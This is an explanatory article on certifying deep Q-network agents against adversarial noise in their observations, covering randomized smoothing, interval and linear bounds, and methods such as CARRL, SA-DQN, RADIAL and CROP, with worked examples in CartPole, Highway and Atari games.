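# Certified robustness of deep Q-network agents to observation noise in classic control, driving simulators and Atari games

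## Agents, environments and perturbed observations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and collects a reward. Over many episodes, each a single game or drive, the agent learns to choose actions that bring a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Observations come from sensors or a video feed, which can be noisy or open to tampering. A robustness certificate is a proof that altering the observations by up to a stated amount cannot change the agent's action, or cannot push its return below a stated level. Much of the work on such certificates concerns deep Q-networks, one family of agents, in simulators of a balancing pole, a highway and a few Atari video games.

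### How a deep Q-network learns and acts

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that maps an observation to one number for each available action. Each number, called a Q-value, estimates the return if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent is greedy, meaning it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues introduced the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, their network processed only the screen's pixels and the game score. They used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well.

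No one has a list of correct Q-values to train on. Training instead relies on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of the situation it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward it earns, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the next state is random, the last term is an average over the possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The right-hand side is the Bellman target. Suppose the network estimates the value of "push right" as 38, the push earns a reward of 1, the best Q-value in the next state is 40, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6, so the estimate is 2.6 too low. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the square of that error.

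The agent stores past experience and learns from small batches drawn from it at random. A second copy of the network, which lags behind the first, usually supplies the target so that the target does not change with every update. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAMP, a method for training agents that have better certificates, though its gains were smaller in Atari than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues refreshed the second copy every 10 steps for the balancing pole and every 1,000 for Atari. Early in training the agent also takes random actions to explore. In the pole task, the share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 16% of training. Wang and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 in every task except the highway. There they used 0.8, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a tenth of an immediate one. For certification they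 added up the rewards without discounting.

Greedy action selection makes the agent vulnerable to small changes in its observations. In an invented example, the pole leans slightly to the right, and the network gives 48.2 to "push right" and 47.9 to "push left". The difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values, here 0.3, is the Q-gap. Someone then alters the reading of the pole's angle by 0.01 radians. The network now gives 47.8 to "push right" and 48.0 to "push left", so the agent pushes the cart left. The pole still leans right, and the simulator computes the next state and reward from its true position, so the wrong push makes the lean worse. An observation perturbation is a change to what the agent sees that leaves the true state untouched, and it can do harm only by changing the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues consider this the realistic threat, because tampering with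 sensor data is generally easier than altering an agent's actions or its network's parameters in real time.

### The test environments

The table describes the environments as Wang and colleagues set them up. Details of the rules come from the simulators' documentation and code, and from *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), an earlier paper on certified returns that used the same one-round version of Pong.

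| Environment | Observation | Size | Actions | Episode length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (CartPole-v0) | Cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity | 4 numbers, or 20 with five frames | 2 | At most 200 steps | 1 per step |
| Highway (highway-fast-v0) | Kinematics of nearby cars, such as positions and speeds; no camera image | A short list of numbers, longer if it covers more cars | 4 | At most 30 simulated seconds | 0 to 1 per step, for speed, lane and no crash |
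| Freeway (Atari) | Grey video frames | 84 × 84 pixels per frame | 3 | At most 250 frames | Game score |
| Pong, one round (Atari) | Grey video frames | 84 × 84 pixels per frame | 6 | To the first goal, typically about 100 steps | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
| Bank Heist (Atari) | Grey video frames | 84 × 84 pixels per frame | 18 | At most 250 frames | Game score |

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on an unmotorized joint, as the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page describes. An episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Each step earns one point, so the return is the number of steps the agent survives. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard versions of these simulators, caps episodes at 200 steps in v0 and 500 in v1,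 so returns from the two versions are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues trained one set of agents on single observations (Cartpole-1) and another on the last five (Cartpole-5).

Highway puts the agent's car on a straight multi-lane road among other vehicles. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the aim is to reach a high speed while avoiding collisions, with some extra reward for keeping right. The "fast" variant has three lanes and 20 other vehicles. By default, the Farama Foundation's code rescales the reward so that the worst possible step, a crash at low speed in the left lane, earns 0 and the best earns 1. A slow car in the left lane still earns two thirds of a point for each step without a crash. Because a crash ends the episode, a Highway return mostly measures how long the car went without crashing and, to a lesser degree, how fast it drove.

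Observations are much larger in the Atari games than in CartPole. One frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, each a grey level from 0 to 255. The network in Wang and colleagues' paper has four input channels, which fits the usual practice of giving a DQN the last four frames together, so each input has 28,224 numbers, compared with 4 in CartPole. Returns also differ widely in scale. Without noise, the agents trained with CAMP averaged 200 in Cartpole-1, 4 in Freeway and 0.91 in one-round Pong, so losing one point is a 0.5% drop in Cartpole-1 and a 25% drop in Freeway.

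Stacking frames could let an adversary tamper with the same frame more than once. Kumar and colleagues let the adversary alter each frame only once, when it first arrives, and the alteration remains for as long as the agent uses the frame. They reason that an adversary can interfere with what the agent observes, but not necessarily with its memory of earlier observations.

### Measuring a perturbation

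A perturbation is a list of numbers, one for each number in the observation, and a norm measures the size of that list as a single number. The l∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a perturbation shifts CartPole's cart position by 0.03 and its pole angle by 0.04 and leaves the other numbers unchanged, its l∞ norm is 0.04 and its l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

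The l2 and l∞ norms of a perturbation stay close when an observation has four numbers, but they can differ greatly when it has thousands. Brightening every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one grey level gives an l∞ norm of 1 and an l2 norm of √7,056 = 84. Changing one pixel by 84 levels gives the same l2 norm but an l∞ norm of 84. Papers also differ in whether they measure pixels from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts the first scale to the second, so an l2 norm of 84 becomes 0.33.

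An agent makes many observations in an episode, so a limit on the adversary has to cover a sequence. Two conventions are in use.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a framework for certifying Q-learning agents, assumes an adversary who may perturb every observation by up to ε, the step budget, in the l2 norm. With ε = 0.05 in CartPole, the adversary could make the 0.03-and-0.04 change above at each of the 200 steps.

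The episode budget, τ, limits the l2 norm of all the perturbations in an episode, concatenated into one vector. Kumar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use this budget. With τ = 0.2, an adversary can make one perturbation of size 0.2, four of size 0.1 (√(4 × 0.01) = 0.2), or one of about 0.014 at each of the 200 steps. An adversary who uses the whole budget on the pole's angle at one step can make an upright pole look tilted by 0.2 radians, almost the 12 degrees at which the episode ends. The perturbations are much fainter in Atari, where the largest budget Wang and colleagues gave their attacks was 89.25 on the 0–255 scale. An adversary who used all of it on one frame could shift every pixel by just over one grey level.

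An adversary who uses a step budget ε at each of H steps uses a total of ε√H, so the CartPole adversary with ε = 0.05 needs an episode budget of 0.05 × √200 ≈ 0.71 over 200 steps. A guarantee for τ = 0.71 therefore covers that adversary, but a guarantee for ε = 0.05 per step does not cover an adversary who uses the whole 0.71 in a single step.

### Random noise and a deliberate adversary

Noise and an adversary both alter observations, but similar-looking sizes mean different things in the two cases. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of an observation's d entries, so its typical l2 norm is σ√d. Wang and colleagues added noise of σ = 12.75 grey levels to Atari frames. For one frame, √d = 84, so the typical norm is 12.75 × 84 = 1,071, twelve times the largest total they allowed an attacker over an entire episode.

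Agents can often play through such noise, because it spreads over all 7,056 directions in which a frame can change and moves the frame only about 12.75 along any one of them. An adversary looks for the direction that most affects the network's output and uses the whole perturbation budget there. If the adversary can read the network's parameters, it can repeatedly compute how the Q-values respond to a small change in each pixel and adjust the frame accordingly. Without such access, it can still query the network and observe the resulting actions. Proofs of robustness have to cover the worst case, so Wu and colleagues assume an adversary who knows how the agent works. The adversary in the paper by Kumar and colleagues can also adapt, choosing each perturbation based on all states, observations and actions up to that point.

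### Randomized smoothing

The best-known way to turn resistance to noise into a proof against adversaries comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, make many copies of x, add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, let f classify them all, and let g return the most frequent answer. Write p₁ for the probability that f gives the most frequent class on a noisy copy, and p₂ for the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within l2 distance R of x, where

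R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The certified radius R is about 0.47 when σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.15.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes, say cat and dog, where the formula shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and f labels a share p₁ of that cloud "cat". When an adversary moves the image by δ, the cloud moves along with it, and "cat" has to keep more than half. Nothing else about f is known, so Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier, of all those that label a share p₁ of the first cloud "cat", would do worst on the second. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, lying σΦ⁻¹(p₁) away from x. Moving the cloud towards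 that boundary by the length of δ leaves "cat" with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of δ. Take p₁ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.3 brings the worst-case share down from 0.90 to about 0.75, and one of size 0.64 brings it to exactly one half, which is where the guarantee stops. The bound is also the best possible for anyone who knows only p₁ and p₂, since the flat-boundary classifier really would fail just beyond it.

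The proof assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size, which is why it carried over to agents. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25, they certified a correct answer within radius 0.5 for 49% of images, and accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. For radius 3 the best choice was σ = 1, which left 12% certified and cut accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. Even a radius of 1 is small, allowing a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel or of 8 levels in each of a thousand.

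The certifier cannot compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so it estimates p₁ by sampling, which is why its results carry phrases like "with 95% confidence". If f outputs "cat" on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, the true p₁ might be a little under 0.9. The certifier therefore uses a statistical lower limit of about 0.88, which reduces the radius for σ = 0.5 from 0.64 to roughly 0.59. At 95% confidence, the limit is too high in at most one run out of twenty. This chance of error comes only from the random draw of the noise. If the limit is correct, no adversary can change the answer with a perturbation inside the radius. More samples tighten the limit, but any finite number of samples still caps the radius. With 1,000 copies, even if f outputs "cat" on all of them, the limit is 0.997 and the radius cannot exceed about 2.75σ.

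### What a certificate covers

Unlike a classifier's predictions, an agent's actions have consequences that accumulate. Wu and colleagues define three quantities that a guarantee can cover.

A robustness certificate can cover an agent's action, its expected return or a percentile of its return. For an action, the certificate gives a radius around one observation within which the agent's choice stays the same. For the expected return, which is the average over many episodes, it gives a proven lower bound under a given perturbation budget. It can also give a lower bound for a percentile of the return, such as the median. Averages and percentiles can differ widely. If an agent scores 200 in 90 out of 100 CartPole episodes and 20 in the other 10, its average is 182, its median 200 and its fifth percentile 20. For someone concerned about rare failures, a lower bound on the fifth percentile is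 the most useful of the three.

If the action at every step is certified, the return is guaranteed as well. But Kumar and colleagues point out that one step without a guarantee can make the resulting certificate for the whole episode worthless or impractical to compute, even though many steps hardly matter. In Pong, the agent's actions matter much less while the ball is far from its paddle than when the ball arrives. Their method instead certifies the return directly and allows some actions to change.

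The other way to assess an agent is to attack it and record the return it keeps, called its empirical robustness. The agent's return under the worst possible attack is at most what it keeps under any particular attack and at least what the certificate guarantees. If a certificate guarantees an average return of 120 and the strongest attack tried leaves 180, the true worst case lies between 120 and 180. Kumar and colleagues found that smoothed agents kept far more return under attack than the certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference and attributed part of it to the attacks, which start using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the moments when a mistake would reduce the return most.

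Attack results have been poor evidence of safety. Cohen and colleagues list classifier defences that withstood the attacks of their day but failed against stronger ones. A stronger attack within the same budget cannot invalidate a certificate, and certificates can be strong enough to matter in practice. In Pong and CartPole, Kumar and colleagues guaranteed smoothed agents a higher return under any attack within the budget than undefended agents achieved under one actual attack.

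A certificate shows that an output is stable but not that it is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything is useless, yet it earns a certificate for every input. A CartPole agent that always pushes left would likewise have every action certified and drop the pole within seconds. A certified lower bound on the return avoids this problem because the return already accounts for the dropped pole. Both kinds of certificate hold only for the type of perturbation they specify. Knocking a camera a few degrees out of line can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, and Cullen and colleagues note that guarantees stated in norms like l2 are unlikely to cover such rotations and shifts.

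## Certifying actions by bounding the network's output

Unlike randomized smoothing, a second way to certify an action uses the network's weights to bound how far each Q-value can move when the observation changes within a known range. If the agent's action keeps the highest Q-value over the whole range, no perturbation within it can change the action. The calculation uses no random sampling, so the result holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

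A deep Q-network computes its Q-values in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and usually passes the result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but ReLUs are harder because each one can be on or off, so the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding the exact range of the outputs is NP-complete. The computing time can therefore rise steeply as the network grows, which rules out exact answers for a robot that has to act in real time. Practical methods instead compute a range that certainly contains the true one but may be wider.

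### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron from the input to the output. Take an invented network that reads only the pole's tilt x, in degrees to the right, and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

Q(right) = 2h₁ − h₂

Q(left) = h₁ + h₂

At a reading of x = 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0. Q(right) is then 4 and Q(left) is 2, so the agent pushes right. If the reading could be wrong by up to 1 degree, x lies between 0 and 2, h₁ between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lower bound on Q(right) combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, giving 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the upper bound is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6. Q(left) lies between 1 and 4. The intervals allow Q(left) to be 4 while Q(right) is 1, so they do not certify the action.

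The action is still safe. The two Q-values are 2 and 1 at x = 0, 4 and 2 at x = 1, and 5 and 4 at x = 2. Both are linear between those points, so "right" has the higher Q-value throughout. The intervals do not show this because they combine h₁ = 1, which occurs only at x = 0, with h₂ = 1, which occurs only at x = 2.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation avoids some of that waste by keeping each neuron's dependence on x. The input to h₁ is positive over the whole range, so h₁ is exactly x + 1. The input to h₂ can have either sign, which makes its ReLU "undecided". The method encloses an undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z can run from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

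u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

For h₂, l is −1 and u is 1, so h₂ lies between 0.5(x − 1) and 0.5x. The lead of "right" over "left" is

Q(right) − Q(left) = h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ (x + 1) − 2 × 0.5x = 1

Q(right) therefore exceeds Q(left) by at least 1 for every x in the range, which certifies the action "right". The calculation has to bound the difference between the two Q-values. Over the range, Q(right) runs from 2 to 5 and Q(left) from 1 to 4, so even exact bounds on each value separately would overlap.

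In a larger network, a program works backwards from the output, replacing each undecided ReLU with one of its lines, until the bound on a Q-value is a weighted sum of the numbers in the observation. The worst case over a box of observations is this sum at the observed values minus, for each number, its uncertainty times the absolute value of its weight. In the example, Q(right) is at least 2 + 1.5x, which is 3.5 at the reading x = 1. With an uncertainty of 1, the worst case is 3.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 2. Each number can have its own uncertainty, which suits observations that mix positions, speeds and angles.

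### Acting on the best worst case

A classifier that fails a robustness check can attach a warning to its answer, but an agent still has to choose an action. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) turned the bounds into CARRL, a rule for choosing actions with a DQN that has already been trained. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over every true state that the observation could represent, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. In the two-neuron example, the linear lower bounds are 2 for "right" and 0.5 for "left", so CARRL pushes right.

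The later paper by Everett and colleagues adds a certificate that bounds how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one. The best action for the true state cannot have a Q-value above the highest upper bound of any action, and the chosen action cannot have one below its own lower bound, so the loss is at most the difference between these two bounds. In the example, the highest upper bound is 5.5 and the lower bound for "right" is 2, so "right" is certified to be at most 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 worse than the best action, although it is in fact the best action. The certificate is about the network's own Q-values, so it applies to real returns only if those Q-values are accurate, which Everett and colleagues assume.

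CARRL's main test was collision avoidance. A small DQN steered one of two simulated agents at a constant 1 metre per second, choosing among 11 changes of heading. It earned 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. The perturbations altered only the other agent's measured position, and the ordinary DQN collided more often as they grew. CARRL collided less as the researchers raised the position error it allowed for, and its reward also rose until that allowance reached about 0.1 metres. Past roughly 0.2 metres the reward fell sharply, and at 2.0 metres the agent moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. This may be partly because very cautious actions take the agent into situations it rarely met in training, where its Q-values are unreliable.

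In CartPole, Lütjens and colleagues added uniform noise of up to ±0.25 to all four numbers in the observation. The ordinary DQN's return fell from 199 to 141, while CARRL, which allowed for errors of up to 0.05, achieved 180. However, CARRL's certificate rarely applied. Each noise value had a one-in-five chance of falling within ±0.05, so all four did at only about one step in 600. At the other steps, the true state lay outside the box CARRL used to compute its bounds.

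The certificate did apply in a later CartPole test, in which Everett and colleagues let an adversary shift every number in the observation by up to 0.075, or about 4 degrees for the pole's angle. The ordinary DQN's return fell from 200 to 105, while CARRL, allowing for errors of up to 0.1, scored the full 200. That score was measured against one attack and is not guaranteed, because the proof covers only the loss in Q-value at each step.

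CARRL's CartPole network had two layers of four units, and computing the bounds took 0.68 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.24 for the plain network. For Pong, Everett and colleagues used the much larger standard Atari network and did not propagate bounds through it. Their adversary found the ball in each frame and moved it down by up to 7 pixels. The defence listed every position the ball could have been in, ran the network on each resulting image and took the action with the best worst case. Over 50 games per setting, the defence scored highest when it allowed for a shift about as large as the adversary's. Checking every case gives the exact worst case, but it is feasible only because this adversary has few options. If it could raise, lower or leave unchanged each of a frame's 7,056 pixels by one grey level, there would be 3 to the power of 7,056 images to check.

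### Why the bounds loosen

The slack in linear bounds comes from undecided ReLUs, whose inputs could be either positive or negative. If the input can lie between −1 and 1, the upper line is at 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output there is 0. If the input can lie between −10 and 10, the line is at 5. Larger perturbations leave more ReLUs undecided and widen the gap at each of them. The wider bounds then make more ReLUs undecided in the next layer. In one collision-avoidance scene with a large position uncertainty, Everett and colleagues sampled the possible states densely and found a lowest Q-value of 0.3 for one action, while the lower bound was 0.16.

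The overestimate multiplies from layer to layer. If each layer made the ranges twice as wide as they should be, they would be 4 times as wide as they should be after two layers and 32 times after five, the number of layers in a typical Atari network.

Large inputs add a second difficulty. Suppose a neuron sums an 8 × 8 patch of pixels with weights of +1 and −1, and an adversary can change every pixel by one grey level. Random changes of that size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 8, but the adversary can match each change to the sign of its weight and move the sum by 64. This is the true worst case for that neuron. However, other neurons apply different weights to the same pixels, and no single perturbation can push all of them to their extremes at once. Interval bounds combine these extremes anyway, just as they paired incompatible values of h₁ and h₂ in the two-neuron example.

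Everett and colleagues compared their fast bounds with tighter ones from a slower method, which solves an optimization problem (a linear program) for each decision. For uncertainties below 0.1, the two methods led to the same action more than 99% of the time, so the looseness of the fast bounds barely affected behaviour in this small network with small perturbations.

Another option is to estimate the bound. If the Q-gap can shrink by at most L per unit of perturbation, the action is safe within a radius of the Q-gap divided by L. CLEVER-Q, a score for Q-networks adapted from image classification, estimates L by measuring slopes at randomly sampled points near the observation and extrapolating from the steepest ones with extreme value statistics. Suppose the Q-gap is 2 and the estimate of L is 4, which gives a radius of 0.5. If a narrow region with a slope of 40 starts 0.1 away and no sample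 lands in it, the gap shrinks to 1.6 by the edge of that region and vanishes 0.04 further on, so the action changes at 0.14, well within the estimated radius.

Smoothing also relies on sampling, but it estimates how often an answer occurs, and standard statistics limit the error of that estimate for any network. Sampling a network's slopes cannot rule out a steeper slope elsewhere, however many samples are taken, unless one assumes something about the network. A radius estimated from sampled slopes can be useful for comparing agents, but it does not prove that any of them is robust.

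### Training networks that bounds can certify

Training can also shape the network so that simple bounds are tight enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, did this with SA-DQN, which adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss. For each observation s in a training batch, with a* the agent's preferred action, the penalty is

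max( max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

The inner maximum runs over every allowed perturbed observation ŝ and every rival action a. It is positive if some perturbation gives a rival a higher value than the preferred action. The penalty stops affecting training once the preferred action leads by at least a small margin c for every allowed ŝ.

No one can compute that inner maximum exactly for an Atari network, so Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a harmful perturbation by adjusting the pixels step by step but may miss the worst one. The second is an upper bound from linear relaxation, which may be higher than the true maximum but is never lower. They combined interval bounds with tighter linear ones, because interval bounds alone are so loose that they can make training unstable. They trained without the penalty for the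 first 1.5 million steps, then slowly increased the allowed perturbation to its full size over the next 4 million. Training took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for an ordinary DQN.

Over 50 episodes, they then measured the share of actions that no perturbation of up to one grey level per pixel (an l∞ norm of 1/255) could change. Road Runner is another Atari game.

| Game | Certified actions, ordinary DQN | Certified actions, SA-DQN with PGD | Certified actions, SA-DQN with bounds | Return without attack, SA-DQN with PGD | Return without attack, SA-DQN with bounds |
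|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0% | 0% | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.9 | 30.0 |
| Bank Heist | 0% | 0% | 98.4% | 1,245 | 1,235 |
| Road Runner | 0% | 0% | 47.5% | 34,032 | 44,638 |

A low share of certified actions can reflect a fragile agent, loose bounds or both. In Pong, the agent trained with PGD kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, yet the bounds certified none of its actions because they were too loose for a network that had not been trained with them. In Road Runner, the attacks did not lower the return of the agent trained with bounds, even though more than half of its actions lacked a certificate.

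Changing every pixel by one grey level at a single step uses nearly all of the l2 budget that Wang and colleagues gave their strongest Atari attack for a whole episode. However, the certificate does not cover every perturbation of that l2 norm; for example, it excludes a large change to a single pixel.

SA-DQN treats all rival actions alike, even when two actions are almost equally good and a switch between them would cost nothing. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, addressed this with a method called RADIAL. Its extra loss adds up, over the rival actions y,

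(Q-value lead of the chosen action a over y) × (overlap of their bounds)

The lead is Q(a) − Q(y) at the unperturbed observation, or zero if y has the higher Q-value. The overlap is the upper bound on Q(y), minus the lower bound on Q(a), plus a safety margin of half the lead, or zero if the result is negative. In the two-neuron network, "right" leads by 2. The interval upper bound for "left" is 4 and the lower bound for "right" is 1, so the overlap is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the loss, lead times overlap, is 2 × 4 = 8. If "right" led by only 0.1 with the same bounds, the loss would be about 0.3, and training would do little to separate the two actions.

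RADIAL uses plain interval bounds, which take little computation. Oikarinen and colleagues report that it needs between a tenth and a half of the computation that SA-DQN does. They decline to call such training a "certified defence" because it provides no certificate for observations the agent has not yet met. A certificate for each new observation still requires computing the bounds for that observation.

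Researchers disagree about whether there is an ideal agent to aim for with these methods. Zhang and colleagues proved that, against the strongest adversary, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Their example has three states and an adversary who can make any state look like any other. The policy that is optimal without an adversary has a value of 100 in each state, which drops to 0 under attack, while choosing actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the attack.

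Li and colleagues (2024), who developed CAR-DQN, reply that small perturbations rarely cause such confusion. If the best action is the same for all observations close to a state, the policy that is optimal without an adversary is also optimal with one. This argument does not apply when perturbations are large enough for an adversary to make two states that call for different actions look alike. They attribute the fragility of trained networks to ordinary training, which reduces the average error in the Bellman equation but can leave large errors at rare observations that an adversary can seek out. CAR-DQN instead trains on an approximation of the largest error near each observation. In 2025 Li and colleagues extended the approach to agents that learn a policy directly instead of Q-values.

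### From certified actions to a certified return

Because 100% of the Pong agent's actions were certified, no adversary within the noise limit could have changed its return in the tested episodes. This guarantee covers only the starting positions in those episodes. The game begins from a random position, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no one can check every possible starting position.

When some actions lack a certificate, finding the worst return would require replaying the game with every sequence of actions the adversary could cause, because the return depends on what follows each mistake. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ sequences. In Bank Heist, where 1.6% of steps are uncertified, a 250-step episode has about four such steps. If all 18 of the game's actions were possible at each, there would be 18⁴, or roughly 105,000, sequences. At Road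 Runner's rate, an episode of the same length would have about 131 uncertified steps, and even two possible actions at each would give more than 10³⁹ sequences. The real count could be higher, because each mistake leads to new states with their own uncertified steps.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest return among all these sequences the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. If the agent and the game are deterministic, it is a lower bound on the return under attack, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with episode length.

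Their practical substitute, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, plays through the episode once. At each step it uses the bounds to find the actions an adversary might be able to cause, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. It takes the one with the lowest Q-value and adds up the rewards. Its running time grows linearly with the number of steps, and its result was often close to the absolute worst-case reward where they computed both.

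The greedy figure is still not a guarantee, because the greedy method follows only one of the sequences that the absolute measure would search. Its result can therefore be higher than the absolute worst case, but never lower. For example, an adversary might be able to cause either an action with a Q-value of 5 or one with a Q-value of 6. The greedy method follows the first, but the second might lead to a part of the game where the agent's actions are much easier to change and the adversary could do more damage.

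## Certifying one action by averaging over noise

Bounds computed from a network's weights loosen with every layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it uses only the network's outputs on noisy inputs. Wu and colleagues adapted it to Q-learning in CROP. Their method for single actions, LoAct, uses local smoothing, which averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. The agent takes the action with the highest average, and LoAct computes a radius within which no perturbation can change that action.

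### From noisy Q-values to a radius

The smoothing formula for classifiers uses probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but a Q-value can be any number. LoAct therefore has to rescale the Q-values:

1. Run the trained agent for a number of episodes and record the lowest and highest Q-values, Vmin and Vmax.
2. At each step, make 10,000 copies of the observation and add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each.
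3. Run the network on every copy and clip the results, so that a Q-value below Vmin becomes Vmin and one above Vmax becomes Vmax.
4. Average the clipped Q-values for each action and take the action with the highest average.
5. Subtract a margin for sampling error from the highest average and add the same margin to the runner-up.
6. Rescale both numbers so that Vmin becomes 0 and Vmax becomes 1, and call them q₁ and q₂.

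If q₁ is larger than q₂, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

The proof relies on a limit to how fast an average over noise can change. Moving the observation by a distance d changes σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d for every action. This value can therefore fall by at most d for the leading action and rise by at most d for the runner-up, so the agent's choice can change only if d is at least r, half the original difference between the two values.

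Suppose the Q-values range from 0 to 10, and the averages are 6 for "right" and 5 for "left". Without the margin, q₁ is 0.6 and q₂ is 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × 0.253 ≈ 0.013.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average when all values lie in a known range. For m copies and an accepted error rate α, the margin is

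(Vmax − Vmin) · √(ln(1/α) / 2m)

With 10,000 copies and α = 0.05, the margin is about 1.2% of the range. It lowers q₁ to 0.588, raises q₂ to 0.512 and reduces the radius to 0.0096. If the lead is smaller than two margins, about 2.4% of the range, LoAct cannot certify the action. The agent still takes it because it must act at every step.

Wu and colleagues needed 2 to 9 seconds on a graphics card to run the network on 10,000 copies, so ten Atari episodes of 500 steps each took 2.5 to 12.5 hours. LoAct can therefore be used to study a trained agent in a simulator, but it is too slow to control a car.

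### Why the range of Q-values matters

Suppose one unusual episode had widened the recorded range in the example to run from −5 to 15. The averages of 6 and 5 would then become 0.55 and 0.5, and the radius would fall from 0.013 to 0.006 (from 0.0096 to 0.0032 with the margin included), although the network and its decision would be the same. The radius depends on the lead as a share of the range, so multiplying every Q-value by ten would not change it.

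This share can be tiny in a task like CartPole. Q-values differ greatly between a steady pole and one about to fall, but a single wrong push on a steady pole does little harm because the agent can correct it at the next step. If the two actions' average Q-values are 48.2 and 47.9 and the range is 0 to 100, the lead is 0.3% of the range. LoAct would then need about 670,000 copies to certify the action at all, and with σ = 0.1 the radius could not exceed 0.0004 however many copies it used.

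No one can run the network on every possible observation, so the true range of Q-values may be wider than the recorded one. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, argue that LoAct can greatly overstate the radius when this happens. In their example, the two leading actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3, σ is 0.1 and there are 100 noisy copies. The radius is 0.086 if the range runs from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if it runs from −10 to 10. Wu and colleagues say the certificate is valid for any range, because they clip the Q-values to that range.

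The two claims are compatible if they concern different agents. Suppose the recorded range is 0 to 10. On every noisy copy, "right" has a Q-value of 5, while "left" has 0 on 90% of the copies and 60 on the rest. The plain average for "left" is 6, but its clipped average is 1. The certificate covers an agent that acts on clipped averages, which goes right, but not one that acts on plain averages, which goes left. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent clips its Q-values when it acts as well as during certification. Clipping can also make the agent worse. If two actions have Q-values of 14 and 12 on every copy, both become 10 and the agent can no longer tell which is better.

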